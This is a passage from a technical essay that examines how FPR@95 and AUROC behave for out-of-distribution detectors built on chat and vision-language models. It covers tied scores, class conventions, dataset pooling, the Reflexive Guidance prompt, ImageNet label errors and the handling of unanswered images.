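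They applied the measure to the models' token probabilities, which seldom tie, and to people's estimates of whether the model was right. Each participant judged 40 questions, and people tend to give round numbers, which makes ties more likely. The models had AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78 and the participants about 0.59 to 0.60. If the code followed the printed formula, which gives no credit for ties, and a fifth of a participant's pairs were tied, that participant's AUC would be 0.10 too low, a large part of the reported gap. The code may well have given ties half credit, which would leave the gap unaffected.

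### A pair of measures that assume different detectors

Giving ties half credit is equivalent to drawing a straight line across the tie on the ROC curve, as shown earlier. AUROC therefore includes operating points that a system could reach only by accepting some inputs at random. The rule that requires a TPR of at least 95% excludes those points. When Kim and colleagues report an FPR@95 of 100% beside an AUROC of 95.57%, the FPR describes a detector limited to its own thresholds, while the AUROC also allows random acceptance.

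The two measures can be put on the same footing in either direction. For InternVL2-76B on iNaturalist:

| Treatment | FPR@95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 100% | 95.57% |
| Straight line across ties for both | 21.3% | 95.57% |
| Only real thresholds for both | 100% | 91.3% |

In the last row, the ROC curve is a staircase. The TPR stays at 0 until the FPR reaches 2.68%, then jumps to 93.82% and stays there until the right-hand edge. The area under the curve is t(1 − f), which equals the AUROC when ties count as losses.

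Both consistent pairs obey the limits given earlier for scores without ties, and the published pair breaks them only because it mixes the two treatments. Even with consistent treatment, the detector looks useless by its FPR@95 of 100% but excellent by its AUROC of 91.3%, because its TPR of 93.82% is below the 95% that FPR@95 requires. AUROC does not require a minimum TPR.

Of the two consistent treatments, the one with real thresholds is closer to what a user would get. But both numbers come from t and f, so reporting those two rates would let a reader calculate every value in this table. Kim and colleagues published the models' responses for each sampled image, so anyone can recompute their results under another rule.

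### Which group is positive

Treating OoD as the positive class leaves AUROC unchanged, but FPR@95 becomes the share of ID inputs flagged as OoD when the detector catches at least 95% of the OoD inputs.

For a two-valued score, swapping the classes changes the TPR from t to 1 − f and the FPR from f to 1 − t. On the 5% sample, InternVL2-76B detects 97.80% of the iNaturalist images, which meets the 95% requirement, so its FPR@95 changes from 2.20% to 4.94%. On NINCO it detects only 48.72%, so its FPR@95 rises from 51.28% to 100%. Its FPR@95 also rises to 100% on Textures, OpenImage-O and SSB-Hard.

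On the 25% sample, the model's TPR of 93.82% is below 95%, so its FPR@95 is 100% on every dataset when ID is the positive class. Making OoD the positive class applies the 95% requirement to the OoD images instead. The model detects 97.3% of the OoD images from iNaturalist, so its FPR@95 on that dataset falls to 6.2%. It stays at 100% on the other four datasets.

Swapping the positive class therefore changes when a two-valued detector's FPR@95 jumps to 100%. With OoD as positive, this happens if the detector accepts more than 5% of the OoD inputs, however few ID inputs it rejects. The two versions of FPR@95 are identical for two normal score distributions with equal spread, so a large difference between them is a sign of an asymmetric ROC curve.

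Most of the papers discussed here treat ID as the positive class. Liang and colleagues say so, and Zhu and colleagues write it into their formulas. *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) defines FPR95 as the share of OoD samples the detector fails to recognise when it accepts most of the ID samples. Kim and colleagues must have used the same convention, because InternVL2-76B's FPR@95 over all OoD images in the 5% sample equals the share of those images that the model assigned to a listed class.

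Software often has the opposite default. The deel-ai documentation labels ID inputs 0 and OoD inputs 1, and lists AUROC and "fpr95tpr" as its default measures. *metric_utils.py* describes the positive group as "class to detect, outliers, or wrongly predicted example scores". But the function takes two lists of scores and treats the first as positive, so the convention depends on the script that calls it. A researcher can get either version of FPR@95 from the same file by swapping the two lists and negating the scores.

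Metric names do not reliably indicate the convention either. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) depends on which class is positive, so papers report it as AUPR-In and AUPR-Out. For ODIN with CIFAR-10 as ID, Yang and colleagues report an AUPR-In of 73.13% and an AUPR-Out of 85.12%. One release of pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics* computes a precision-recall area from the scores and labels as given and calls it AUPR-OUT, while another release calls the result of the same computation AUPR-IN. Anyone comparing AUPR values from the two releases would have to check which label meant OoD in each. A mix-up would not show up in AUROC, which is the same whichever class is treated as positive.

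The same problem arises when the FPR is fixed instead of the TPR. Yang and colleagues also report the share of ID images that a model both accepts and classifies correctly at FPRs of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The example score with an FPR of 2.9% would get zero at the first three levels if only real thresholds count, and at most 94% at the fourth.

### Pooling or averaging

Most benchmarks have several OoD datasets, and evaluators combine them in two ways. Kim and colleagues pool the images into one OoD set for their "All OoD" column. Zhu and colleagues average the results over four datasets and Yang and colleagues over six, weighting each dataset equally. Liang and colleagues list every dataset separately.

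When ID is the positive class, pooling the OoD datasets also averages their separate FPR@95 and AUROC values, but weights each dataset by its number of scored images. SSB-Hard has 57% of the OoD images in Kim and colleagues' sample but a fifth of the weight in a plain average. The table gives FPR@95 first, then AUROC, and the averages are calculated from Kim and colleagues' separate results.

| Detector | Pooled, as published | Plain average of five datasets |
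|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.50% / 88.50% | 14.91% / 92.82% |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 32.97% / 85.74% | 17.74% / 91.24% |
| OpenCLIP | 61.42% / 83.54% | 54.36% / 87.29% |
| GLM-4v | 100.00% / 77.86% | 100.00% / 80.63% |
| InternVL2-76B | 100.00% / 74.14% | 100.00% / 82.39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.01% / 73.69% | 33.81% / 81.84% |

Every detector scores better in the plain average than in the pooled results, except where FPR@95 stays at 100%. GLM-4v is ahead of InternVL2-76B and Claude on pooled AUROC but behind both in the plain average. Its AUROC varies only from 74% to 83% across the datasets, so reweighting them changes its overall score little. InternVL2-76B ranges from 62% on SSB-Hard to 96% on iNaturalist and gains more than eight points when SSB-Hard counts for less. In both columns, Claude is better than OpenCLIP on FPR@95 but worse on AUROC.

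Comparing one detector's average over datasets with another's average weighted by number of images can create a false difference. Kim and colleagues quote a near-OoD AUROC of 84.84% for SCALE, a detector for ordinary image classifiers, averaged over two datasets. GPT-4o's average over the same two datasets is higher, at 86.7%. Weighted by the number of images, GPT-4o's figure would be about 82.5%, and it would seem to perform worse than SCALE.

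Pooling weights each dataset by its size, which depends on how its creators collected images rather than on which OoD inputs a system will meet. In Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 benchmark, pooling would give Places365, with 35,195 OoD images, six times the weight of Texture, with 5,640. A plain average weights the two equally, which is just as arbitrary, but the weights don't change when someone takes a larger sample of one dataset.

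An average across OoD datasets describes a single detector only if the detector was the same for every dataset. Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN separately for each OoD dataset, choosing the settings that minimised FPR at 95% TPR on 1,000 held-out images. They report that the choice of tuning images seems unimportant, but an average of their ODIN results still combines several differently tuned detectors. Pooling the OoD datasets would require choosing one set of settings for all of them.

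When OoD is the positive class, the pooled FPR@95 is also no longer a weighted average of the per-dataset values, because the threshold depends on the OoD images. On the 5% sample, InternVL2-76B's values are then 4.94% for iNaturalist and 100% for the other four datasets, with an unweighted average of 81.0%. Pooling the OoD images gives 100%, because the model detects only 55.54% of them. No weighted average that includes iNaturalist could reach 100%. AUROC remains a weighted average under either convention.

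## Reflexive Guidance: AUROC improves while FPR@95 worsens

Like tied scores, very low scores on a few ID images can give a detector a high FPR@95 despite a high AUROC. This happened with Reflexive Guidance (ReGuide), Kim and colleagues' method for improving a chat model's detection. ReGuide raised GPT-4o's AUROC by almost five points but also raised its FPR@95 by more than six.

### Forty extra class names

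ReGuide queries the model twice per image. In the first query, the model writes 40 class names, 20 for things that look similar to the image and 20 for things that look different or belong to another domain. The prompt rules out the ID names. Kim and colleagues then delete duplicates and any suggestion that exactly matches an ID name.

The second query repeats the base prompt with the 40 names added to the list, so the model rates 241 options. The detection score is still the largest softmax value of an ID class. An image therefore scores low if the model gives its highest rating to a suggested name or to "none of these classes". Kim and colleagues say the added names are the only change to the prompt, but their printed version also has one sample answer instead of two.

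The suggestions give the model names it can assign to an OoD image. For example, the model had classified an image of a doughnut as "bagel", an ID class, but with ReGuide it answered "chocolate dipped donut", one of the suggested names.

EOE, the CLIP detector described earlier, also adds outlier names, but it derives them from the ID names and uses the same ones for every image. Kim and colleagues tried this approach with InternVL2-26B. GPT-4o saw only the ID list and wrote 40 outlier names, including "lynx", "walrus" and "skyscraper".

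The results below are for the 5% sample, with all OoD datasets pooled. FPR@90 is the FPR at the highest threshold that accepts at least 90% of the ID images. The last column gives the share of OoD images that the model assigned to a suggested name or to the rejection class.

| Model and prompt | FPR@90 | FPR@95 | AUROC | OoD images assigned to a non-ID class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.62% | 19.34% | 89.85% | 83.92% |
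| GPT-4o, ReGuide | 4.02% | 25.66% | 94.61% | 95.97% |
| InternVL2-76B | 44.46% | 44.46% | 75.30% | 55.54% |
| InternVL2-76B, ReGuide | 8.92% | 64.36% | 90.60% | 91.07% |
| InternVL2-26B | 73.12% | 73.12% | 63.11% | 26.88% |
| InternVL2-26B, names from text | 62.41% | 62.64% | 65.88% | not reported |
| InternVL2-26B, ReGuide | 10.24% | 10.27% | 93.19% | 89.13% |

(The 89.13% is doubtful. The counts behind it would leave 618 usable answers for ID images, but the sample has only 400 ID images.)

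InternVL2-26B improved on every measure, and its own suggestions helped far more than GPT-4o's text-based ones, even though GPT-4o is the stronger model. Kim and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's suggestions being a fixed list, which cannot adapt to what an image shows. On the Textures dataset, the text-based suggestions even lowered AUROC, from 85.25% to 83.51%.

GPT-4o and InternVL2-76B assigned more OoD images to non-ID classes than before, as intended. Their AUROC and FPR@90 improved, but their FPR@95 got worse.

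### The sixteenth-lowest ID image

In a sample of this size, FPR@95 depends on very few ID images. With ReGuide, GPT-4o gave usable answers for about 309 of them. (Kim and colleagues' counts imply 312, but their accuracy and FPR figures fit 309 better, and the threshold is the same either way.) To reach a TPR of 95%, the detector must accept at least 294 of the 309. It can therefore reject at most 15, so the 16th-lowest ID score sets the threshold. For InternVL2-76B, which gave usable answers for 375 ID images, the 19th-lowest score sets it.

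In the earlier example with 20 ID inputs, two very low ID scores were enough to give detector A an FPR@95 of 100%, even though its AUROC was 90%.

Something similar but less extreme happened with ReGuide. GPT-4o assigned 4.03% of the OoD images to an ID class, almost the same as its FPR@90 of 4.02%. The 90% threshold therefore separates the images that the model put in a listed class from those it rejected. Fewer than 95% of the ID images were put in a listed class, so the 95% threshold must be low enough to include some of the rejected images. This lower threshold accepts another 21.6% of the OoD images for GPT-4o and another 55.4% for InternVL2-76B.

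The order of the scores within the rejected group means little. It can depend solely on the number the model gave its top non-ID option, as in InternVL2-26B's answers for the caracal and the bucket. So the size of the rise in FPR@95 depends partly on whether the model wrote 95 or 100 for a class outside the ID list.

GPT-4o classified 283 of the 309 ID images correctly (91.59%), so it chose a listed class for at least that many, but for fewer than the 294 needed to reach 95% TPR. Removing at most 12 of the ID images it rejected would lower its FPR@95 from 25.66% to about 4%. For InternVL2-76B, removing at most 17 such images out of 375 ID images would lower it from 64.36% to about 9%.

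AUROC is much less sensitive, because one image in 309 can change it by at most 0.32 points, but GPT-4o's separate results show that it still changes. Each cell gives FPR@90, FPR@95 and AUROC, in percent.

| OoD dataset | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, ReGuide |
|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 8.57 / 14.76 / 93.96 | 0.49 / 18.72 / 96.76 |
| SSB-Hard | 29.25 / 34.50 / 82.28 | 7.53 / 31.17 / 92.56 |
| iNaturalist | 0.81 / 1.83 / 98.11 | 0.00 / 17.05 / 97.08 |
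| Textures | 5.60 / 6.47 / 95.37 | 1.32 / 26.43 / 95.96 |
| OpenImage-O | 1.21 / 3.63 / 97.82 | 0.15 / 19.66 / 96.82 |

On iNaturalist and OpenImage-O, ReGuide made AUROC worse too. GPT-4o already accepted almost no iNaturalist images at 90% TPR, so there was little to gain, and the low-scoring ID images lowered AUROC by about a point. On SSB-Hard, by contrast, GPT-4o had wrongly accepted so many images that ReGuide improved all three measures. The rise in pooled AUROC comes almost entirely from this dataset, which supplies about half of the OoD images.

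In their appendix, Kim and colleagues plot the ROC curves of GPT-4o and InternVL2-26B and describe both as improved by ReGuide, adding that GPT-4o's FPR falls more gradually as TPR comes down from 100%. But ReGuide improves GPT-4o's curve over only part of the range. The model's pooled FPR is lower with ReGuide at 90% TPR and higher at 95%, so the curves with and without ReGuide must cross in between. For GPT-4o, ReGuide is therefore the better choice if a user can accept wrongly rejecting 10% of the ID images, but not if the limit is 5%.

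### Are the labels to blame?

Kim and colleagues attribute the higher FPR@95 to a small subset of ID images with ambiguous or inaccurate labels, and argue that it is not a negative effect of ReGuide. In their explanation, a model with strong visual recognition suggests a name that fits such an image better than its label does, then chooses that name with high confidence. InternVL2-26B would avoid the problem because its recognition is weaker.

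The drop in FPR@90, which they cite as further support, would have happened in the same way if all the labels had been correct and the model had misjudged 7% of the ID images. FPR@90 ignores the lowest-scoring 10% of ID images, regardless of why they scored low.

The examples in the appendix are more direct evidence. Kim and colleagues show five ID images there as problem cases.

| Label | Model | Class or classes with the highest number |
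|---|---|---|
| Grand piano | GPT-4o | "grand piano mechanism", 99.99 |
| Canoe | GPT-4o | "kayaking gear", 100.00 |
| Chimpanzee | GPT-4o | "monkey figurine", 95.00 |
| Wheelbarrow | GPT-4o | "wheelbarrow" and "wheel", 90.00 each |
| Bee | InternVL2-26B | "cactus flower", 100.00 |

None of these labels clearly names something absent from the image. The mechanism of a grand piano is part of a grand piano. The bee is in its picture, but it is small, and a plant resembling a cactus fills most of the frame. The chimpanzee is a figurine, so its label is debatable. GPT-4o predicted "wheelbarrow" for the wheelbarrow, and the tie with "wheel" gives that image a score of 50%, far above any confidently rejected image. In the other four answers, every ID class got 0, so those images rank at the very bottom.

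ReGuide's first query also contributes to the problem because it forbids the ID names. For an ID image, the model has to suggest the next-best description, which may be a part, a subtype or a toy version of the true class. The suggestions included "concert grand" for the piano and "chimpanzee toy" for the chimpanzee. The clean-up step removes neither, because it only catches exact matches. A photograph of a concert grand could therefore be labelled correctly and described correctly by the model, and still count as a rejected ID image.

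A stricter filter could delete suggestions narrower than an ID class, but that would probably undo much of the gain on SSB-Hard, where some OoD classes are subtypes of ID classes. Under the benchmark's labels, the model should reject a wild boar when the list has "pig" but accept a concert grand when the list has "grand piano". The prompt gives the model no rule for telling these cases apart.

Kim and colleagues also compared the prompts on 1,430 images for which all three models gave usable answers both with and without ReGuide. With ReGuide, GPT-4o's AUROC rose from 88.62% to 93.90%, but its FPR@95 also rose, from 19.50% to 36.61%. Label errors alone cannot explain this difference, because both runs used the same images and labels. At most, they explain why ReGuide has this effect on certain images.

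The accuracies on this set give a further check. They are consistent with a total of 179 ID images, of which GPT-4o classified 168 correctly without ReGuide and 165 with it. So for at least three images, GPT-4o chose the dataset's label without its own suggestions but not with them. With ReGuide, InternVL2-26B chose the dataset's label for 172 of the 179. GPT-4o missed the 95% requirement, so it must have rejected at least nine images, and the smaller model chose the dataset's label for at least two of those. These numbers are small, but a few images can move the threshold, which is the ninth-lowest of the 179 ID scores.

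### Label errors in ImageNet

The explanation is still plausible in general, because the ID images come from ImageNet, where many labels are wrong or incomplete. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) traces this to the way the dataset's creators checked labels. They showed annotators an image with one proposed label, asked only whether that label was valid, and told them to ignore other objects. A label can therefore name something other than the most prominent object, as with the bee.

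*When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) cites an earlier finding that roughly 20% of ImageNet validation images have more than one valid label, and *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) estimates label errors at about 20%. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues had trained annotators relabel the whole validation set. They found that about 12% of the original labels are incorrect, 33.3% of the images have several valid labels, and 3.8% contain no object from any of the 1,000 classes.

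Some wrong labels don't affect FPR@95. The detection score is the highest value among all ID classes, so a lion labelled "tiger" still scores high if both animals are on the list. Images that show nothing on the list matter most. At a rate of 3.8%, GPT-4o's 309 ID images would include about 12 of them, and a detector that made no mistakes would score them all low. The 95% requirement allows only 15 ID images to fall below the threshold, so these would account for most of that number. The rate for the 200 classes in this benchmark could be higher or lower, since Volkov and colleagues give figures for all 1,000.

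It is less clear that GPT-4o's alternatives are better than the labels they replace. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested the same version of GPT-4o on relabelled images from 625 ImageNet classes. Its accuracy rose from 76.40% to 82.36% with the new labels, so the old labels had understated its ability. Part of the gain comes from more lenient scoring, which accepts any of several valid labels and counts every answer as correct for the 4.3% of images with no valid label.

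For 1,894 images, the annotators found exactly one valid label and it differed from the original. GPT-4o gave the new label for only 38.28% of these. Kisel and colleagues also had annotators review difficult images on which GPT-4o disagreed with the new labels, and they adopted or added its answer in about half of the cases. GPT-4o's disagreement with a label is therefore weak evidence that its own name for the object is right. (A detector doesn't need the right name, though. It only has to notice that no listed class fits.)

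Kim and colleagues do not report how many of the rejected ID images have a wrong label. Volkov and colleagues published their annotations, so one may be able to compare them directly with the published responses. For GPT-4o, this would involve at most 26 images.

### The user still loses the image

The higher FPR@95 can also be read as a real loss in performance. Someone collecting photographs of bees would miss the bee on the cactus, whether or not an annotator should have labelled the cactus too. In discussing ReGuide's limitations, Kim and colleagues warn that when the target object is small, the model may attend to other objects and suggest unhelpful classes. The bee image fits that description, yet elsewhere they treat the same behaviour as a labelling problem.

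The cause does matter for an image that shows nothing on the list. A filter should flag such an image, so a benchmark that counts it as a wrongly rejected ID image makes FPR@95 look worse than it is. But better test labels would not stop ReGuide from rejecting images with several objects, and many photographs from users will contain more than one object, as a third of ImageNet's images do.

The figurine falls between these two cases. Volkov and colleagues faced the same question with toy guns. They keep the class label for such objects but mark them as a "rendition". The figurine is still a chimpanzee under that rule, so GPT-4o was wrong to reject it. A user who wants only live animals would disagree, and could state that requirement in the prompt.

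## Answers that cannot be scored

Every FPR@95 and AUROC reported so far for a chat model leaves out the images for which the model gave no usable answer. Kim and colleagues computed both measures only on valid responses, meaning answers that follow the prompt's rules and can be turned into a score. In their 25% sample, InternVL2-76B gave a valid response for 97.36% of images and InternVL2-26B for only 62.68%. Qwen-VL-Chat, another open model, gave only 107 valid responses (0.46%), so they left out its results. OpenCLIP, by contrast, computes a score for every image.

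| Model | Valid responses | Most common failures |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-76B | 97.36% | class not on the list (353), mismatch (212) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 91.92% | mismatch (1,558) |
| GLM-4v | 89.00% | could not identify the image (1,419), mismatch (775) |
| GPT-4o | 85.49% | could not identify the image (3,225) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.39% | could not identify the image (2,550), class not on the list (1,940) |
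| LLaVA-v1.6 | 71.63% | mismatch (6,533) |
| InternVL2-26B | 62.68% | no counts published |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 0.46% | wrong format (13,160), class listed twice (5,857) |

A "mismatch" is an answer whose predicted class is not the one with the highest confidence. In one mismatch, the predicted class was "great white shark", with a confidence of 0, while "hammerhead" had 100.

### Some failures still contain a score

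The detection score uses only the confidence numbers, so an evaluator could compute it for a mismatched answer too. Kim and colleagues discard these answers because they regard following instructions as one of a model's key abilities. If they had kept the mismatched answers, 98.7% of Gemini's answers and almost 100% of LLaVA's would have counted as valid.

An answer that names a class outside the list is harder to score. "Basketball player" is not one of the 200 ID classes, and a model that gives this answer may have correctly detected that no class on the list fits. In that case, dropping the answer removes a successful detection from the results.

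Kim and colleagues keep answers that leave out some classes, since a missing class counts as 0. Every model in the table except Qwen-VL-Chat gave at most two such answers, but they were the main problem with an early version of the prompt, which had no guidelines or sample answers. With that version, InternVL2-76B produced 1,280 failures on 4,170 images, 886 of them with missing classes. The final prompt cut the total to 147 and those with missing classes to 34. Other failures fell less steeply, from 394 to 113.

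Most of GPT-4o's invalid responses cannot be repaired because they contain no numbers. In 3,225 of 3,342 cases, the model replied that it could not identify the image or could not help. Kim and colleagues write that Claude rarely gives such replies, but their own count of 2,550 contradicts this. They suggest that proprietary models are more cautious when uncertain, and that some of the replies are refusals of inappropriate content. All three proprietary models declined images labelled "undies" and "uzi", while the open models answered.

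Shorter class lists do not always produce more valid answers. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, InternVL2-26B's share of valid answers rose to 99.80%, but GPT-4o's fell to 66.42%. Kim and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's drop to the low resolution of the images.

### Which images go unanswered

On the 5% sample, Kim and colleagues report 3,652 valid responses from GPT-4o, 3,278 of them for OoD images. GPT-4o therefore answered 374 of the 400 ID images (93.5%) and 87.0% of the 3,770 OoD images. This difference suggests that failures are not uniform across the datasets, although Kim and colleagues state that each kind of failure occurs uniformly.

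The gap seems to come from SSB-Hard. The pooled FPR weights each dataset by its number of answered images, so those numbers can be estimated from the published FPRs. By this estimate, GPT-4o answered about 81% of the SSB-Hard images and 94% of the other OoD images. All the inappropriate images that Kim and colleagues found came from SSB-Hard, which may explain part of the difference.

GPT-4o also detects OoD images least well on SSB-Hard, so losing more of that dataset's images improves the pooled result. The same imbalance appears in the 25% sample. If each dataset had kept its original weight there, GPT-4o's FPR@95 would have been 24.8% instead of 23.5%, and its AUROC 87.9% instead of 88.5%. This correction assumes that, within each dataset, GPT-4o would have done as well on the unanswered images as on the others.

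That assumption could be too generous. A model that declines only the images that are hardest for it removes its worst scores from the test. This improves FPR@95 the most, because the lowest-scoring ID images set the threshold. Suppose a detector has normally distributed scores like those fitted to OpenCLIP earlier, with an FPR@95 of 60.5% and an AUROC of 83.5%. If it could decline the 6.5% of ID images with the lowest scores, it would reach 95% TPR by accepting 95% of the remaining ID images, or 88.8% of the original set. Its FPR@95 would fall to about 43.5% and its AUROC would rise to about 87%, with no change in how it scores any image.

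### Two checks on the comparison

OpenCLIP improved only slightly when Kim and colleagues reran it on just the 19,689 images that GPT-4o had answered, so easier images do not explain GPT-4o's lead on those images.

The rerun measures how hard the images GPT-4o declined are for OpenCLIP. It doesn't show how GPT-4o would have scored them, since the two models may find different images hard. OpenCLIP found the declined images somewhat harder than the ones GPT-4o answered. If GPT-4o also left 6.5% of the ID images unanswered in the 25% sample, OpenCLIP classified about 78% of those correctly, compared with 88.08% of the ones GPT-4o answered.

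Kim and colleagues also compared the models on the 5,707 images, about a quarter of the sample, for which every model except Qwen-VL-Chat gave a valid response. Each cell lists FPR@95, then AUROC, over all OoD images.

| Detector | All images it answered | Images all models answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.50% / 88.50% | 25.69% / 86.44% |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 32.97% / 85.74% | 35.45% / 82.09% |
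| OpenCLIP | 61.42% / 83.54% | 63.06% / 81.69% |
| GLM-4v | 100.00% / 77.86% | 100.00% / 74.92% |
| InternVL2-26B | 75.95% / 61.63% | 69.38% / 65.14% |

All the detectors, including those omitted here, rank in the same order by AUROC on both sets, so the ranking is not caused by differences in which images the models answered. FPR@95 is less stable, since InternVL2-76B's value drops from 100% to 50.44% on the shared images.

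On SSB-Hard, OpenCLIP's AUROC was lower for the shared images (73.01%) than for the full sample (78.36%), so the shared images are not simply the easy ones. This may be because models tend to give off-list answers for OoD images that clearly show something else, which would leave the more confusable images in the shared set. InternVL2-26B's results fit this explanation, since in the 5% sample it gave no valid response for 41% of the OoD images, compared with 23% of the ID images.

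The models also seem to fail on largely different images. The shared set contains 24.8% of the sample, close to the 24.6% expected if their failures were independent, which is the product of the seven valid shares. If the models all failed on the same images, the shared set could have been as large as 62.68%.

A shared set compares models fairly on the images it contains, but it doesn't measure their performance on the other three quarters of the sample. The set also depends on which models are included. Adding Qwen-VL-Chat would have shrunk it to at most 107 images and changed every other model's result.

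### Counting unanswered images as flagged

A working system has to do something with an image for which the model returns no score. The cautious choice is to flag it, which amounts to giving it a score below all others. Let a be the share of ID images without an answer, b the share of OoD images without one, and A the AUROC on the answered images. The AUROC over all images is then

AUROC = (1 − a)(1 − b)A + (1 − a)b + ab/2

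The first term covers pairs in which the model answered for both images. The second covers pairs of an answered ID image and an unanswered OoD image, in which the ID image always scores higher. The third covers pairs in which the model answered for neither image, which count as ties. A pair of an unanswered ID image and an answered OoD image contributes zero.

Assume, for illustration, that GPT-4o's missing answers in the 25% sample were spread evenly, so that a and b are both 14.5%. If both shares equal u, the formula simplifies to

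AUROC − 50% = (1 − u)² × (A − 50%)

When unanswered images all receive the lowest score, GPT-4o's AUROC falls from 88.5% to 78.1%, below OpenCLIP's 83.54%. Its FPR@95 rises from 23.5% to 100%. A threshold that accepts every answered image reaches a TPR of only 85.5%, so reaching 95% requires a lower threshold, which accepts all the unanswered images as well.

The counts from the 5% sample contradict the even spread. If GPT-4o left only 6.5% of the ID images unanswered in the 25% sample as well, b would be 15.4% and its AUROC would be 84.9%, slightly better than OpenCLIP's. But its FPR@95 would still be 100%, worse than OpenCLIP's, because 6.5% is above the 5% of ID images that the threshold may reject. The 6.5% comes from 26 of 400 images, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4.5% to 9.4%, so the true share could be just below the 5% limit.

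Flagging can also improve a model's AUROC while worsening its FPR@95. In the 5% sample, InternVL2-26B's AUROC would rise from 63.1% to 64.8%, because the model failed to answer more often on OoD images than on ID images, but its FPR@95 would also rise, from 73.12% to 100%.

Unanswered images also affect the comparison of prompts. With Reflexive Guidance, GPT-4o answered only about 309 of the 400 ID images in the 5% sample, down from 374 with the original prompt. The method raised AUROC on the answered images, but if unanswered images were flagged as OOD under both prompts, it would lower AUROC from 85.7% to about 76%. A system could avoid much of this loss by using the original prompt whenever the longer one left an image unanswered.

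### Dropping, accepting or a neutral score

An evaluator could also accept unanswered images or give them a neutral score of 0.5. The table shows the results of each choice for GPT-4o with the original prompt, using the answer counts from the 5% sample. It gives ranges because the published results do not determine every point on the model's ROC curve.

| Treatment of unanswered images | AUROC | FPR@95 |
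|---|---|---|
| Dropped, as published | 89.85% | 19.34% |
| Flagged | 85.7% | 100% |
| Accepted | 79.1% | 27–30% |
| Neutral score of 0.5 | 89.2–89.8% | 27–30% |

The neutral score hardly affects AUROC because GPT-4o's scores cluster near 0 and 1. Most answered ID images still score higher than an unanswered OoD image, and an unanswered ID image still scores higher than most answered OoD images. But answered ID images scoring 0.5 or higher make up less than 95% of all ID images, so reaching 95% TPR requires a threshold low enough to accept the unanswered images too. This adds 492 OoD images, or 13% of the total, to the false positives.

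A score of 0.5 is neutral only if it falls in the middle of the other scores. If a model always gives a confidence between 80 and 100, an image scored at 50 ranks last, as if the evaluator had flagged it. An MCM detector for 100 classes gives scores that all lie near 0.01, so a score of 0.5 would rank first.

Two papers from 2026 drop answers that cannot be scored, although neither studies OoD images. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for detecting false answers from language models. It uses GPT-4o-mini to label each answer as correct, hallucinated or an abstention, then excludes abstentions and invalid labels before computing AUROC. The questions included in an AUROC therefore depend on where the language model abstained.

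In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) asked six vision-language models to rate their confidence, from 0 to 100, in answers they had just given. Some replies contained no number, often because the model wrote a phrase like "somewhat confident". Zhang dropped these replies, which made up 4% to 11% of the samples for each combination of model and benchmark, but kept those samples when evaluating other confidence signals. The AUROCs of two signals can therefore be computed on different samples.

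Zhang reports typical AUROCs of 55% to 65% for written confidence on the POPE benchmark. If the missing replies were spread evenly over right and wrong answers, giving them all the lowest score would reduce an AUROC of 60% to 59.2% with 4% of replies missing, or to 57.9% with 11% missing. FPR@95, which Zhang does not report, would be far more sensitive, because its threshold can exclude only 5% of right answers, enough to cover a missing share of 4% but not 11%.

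On POPE, which asks whether an object is present in an image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B repeated a single token endlessly for 333 of 500 questions. Zhang excluded these unusable answers instead of counting them as errors, because the paper is about whether models use the images they are given, and a decoding fault is a different problem. The model's accuracy was 74% on the remaining 167 questions, but would have been about 25% for a user who asked all 500.

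## Scores with more distinct values from the same model

Even when a model answers in the required format, it writes confidences with few distinct values, and the resulting ties can leave no threshold with a TPR near 95%. An evaluator can get other scores from the same model by repeating the question and counting how often the answers agree, or by reading the probabilities of the output tokens. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) compares such scores on text classification. In that study and the multimodal studies below, AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. None of these studies tests OoD detection.

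### Writing, voting and token probabilities

A written confidence score requires only the model's text. The prompt asks for an answer and a number, usually from 0 to 100, which takes a few extra tokens. The scale allows 101 whole numbers, but models tend to use only a handful of them.

To compute a vote share, the evaluator sends the same prompt n times, sampling tokens with some randomness. The score is the share of answers that agree with the most common one. This works with any model that returns text, but it costs n times as much. With four answers per image, Kim and colleagues would have paid about $912 instead of $228 to run Claude on 4,170 images. The score also has at most n possible values. With four answers and two classes, there are only three (2/4, 3/4 and 4/4), because one class always gets at least two votes. An OoD detector could use the share of answers that name a listed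 class, which has n + 1 possible values.

Before writing each token, the model assigns a probability to every token it could write, and the evaluator reads the probability of the one that names the chosen class. This takes one call and no extra output, and ties are rare because the probabilities have many decimal places. However, the provider has to return these probabilities. Merdjanovska and colleagues list OpenAI and Claude among the interfaces that do not, while *Instinct vs. Reflection* uses token probabilities from GPT-4o, so access evidently varies. Some interfaces return probabilities for only a limited number of tokens, so some options in a list of 201 would have no probability.

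### Eight values for 872 sentences

Merdjanovska and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four datasets. In one, SST-2, the models label 872 test sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The other three tasks are rating sentiment on a five-level scale, classifying questions by topic, and judging the relevance of products to search queries.

On SST-2, Qwen3-32B wrote only eight different confidences: 60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98. More than half were 95. Averaged over the four datasets, the five most common values made up 92% of its confidences and 96% of Claude's. When the models reasoned before answering, these shares fell only to 89% and 90%. On a scale from 0 to 9, the share rose to 99% for both models.

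Suppose a user of Qwen3-32B wants at least 98% of the accepted SST-2 labels to be correct. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% gives an accuracy of 97.9%. The next available threshold rejects 39.7%, so the user must reject another 16.1% of the sentences to gain the last 0.1 percentage points. InternVL2-76B's FPR@95 of 100% also results from a large gap between available thresholds.

### Joining the points of an accuracy-rejection curve

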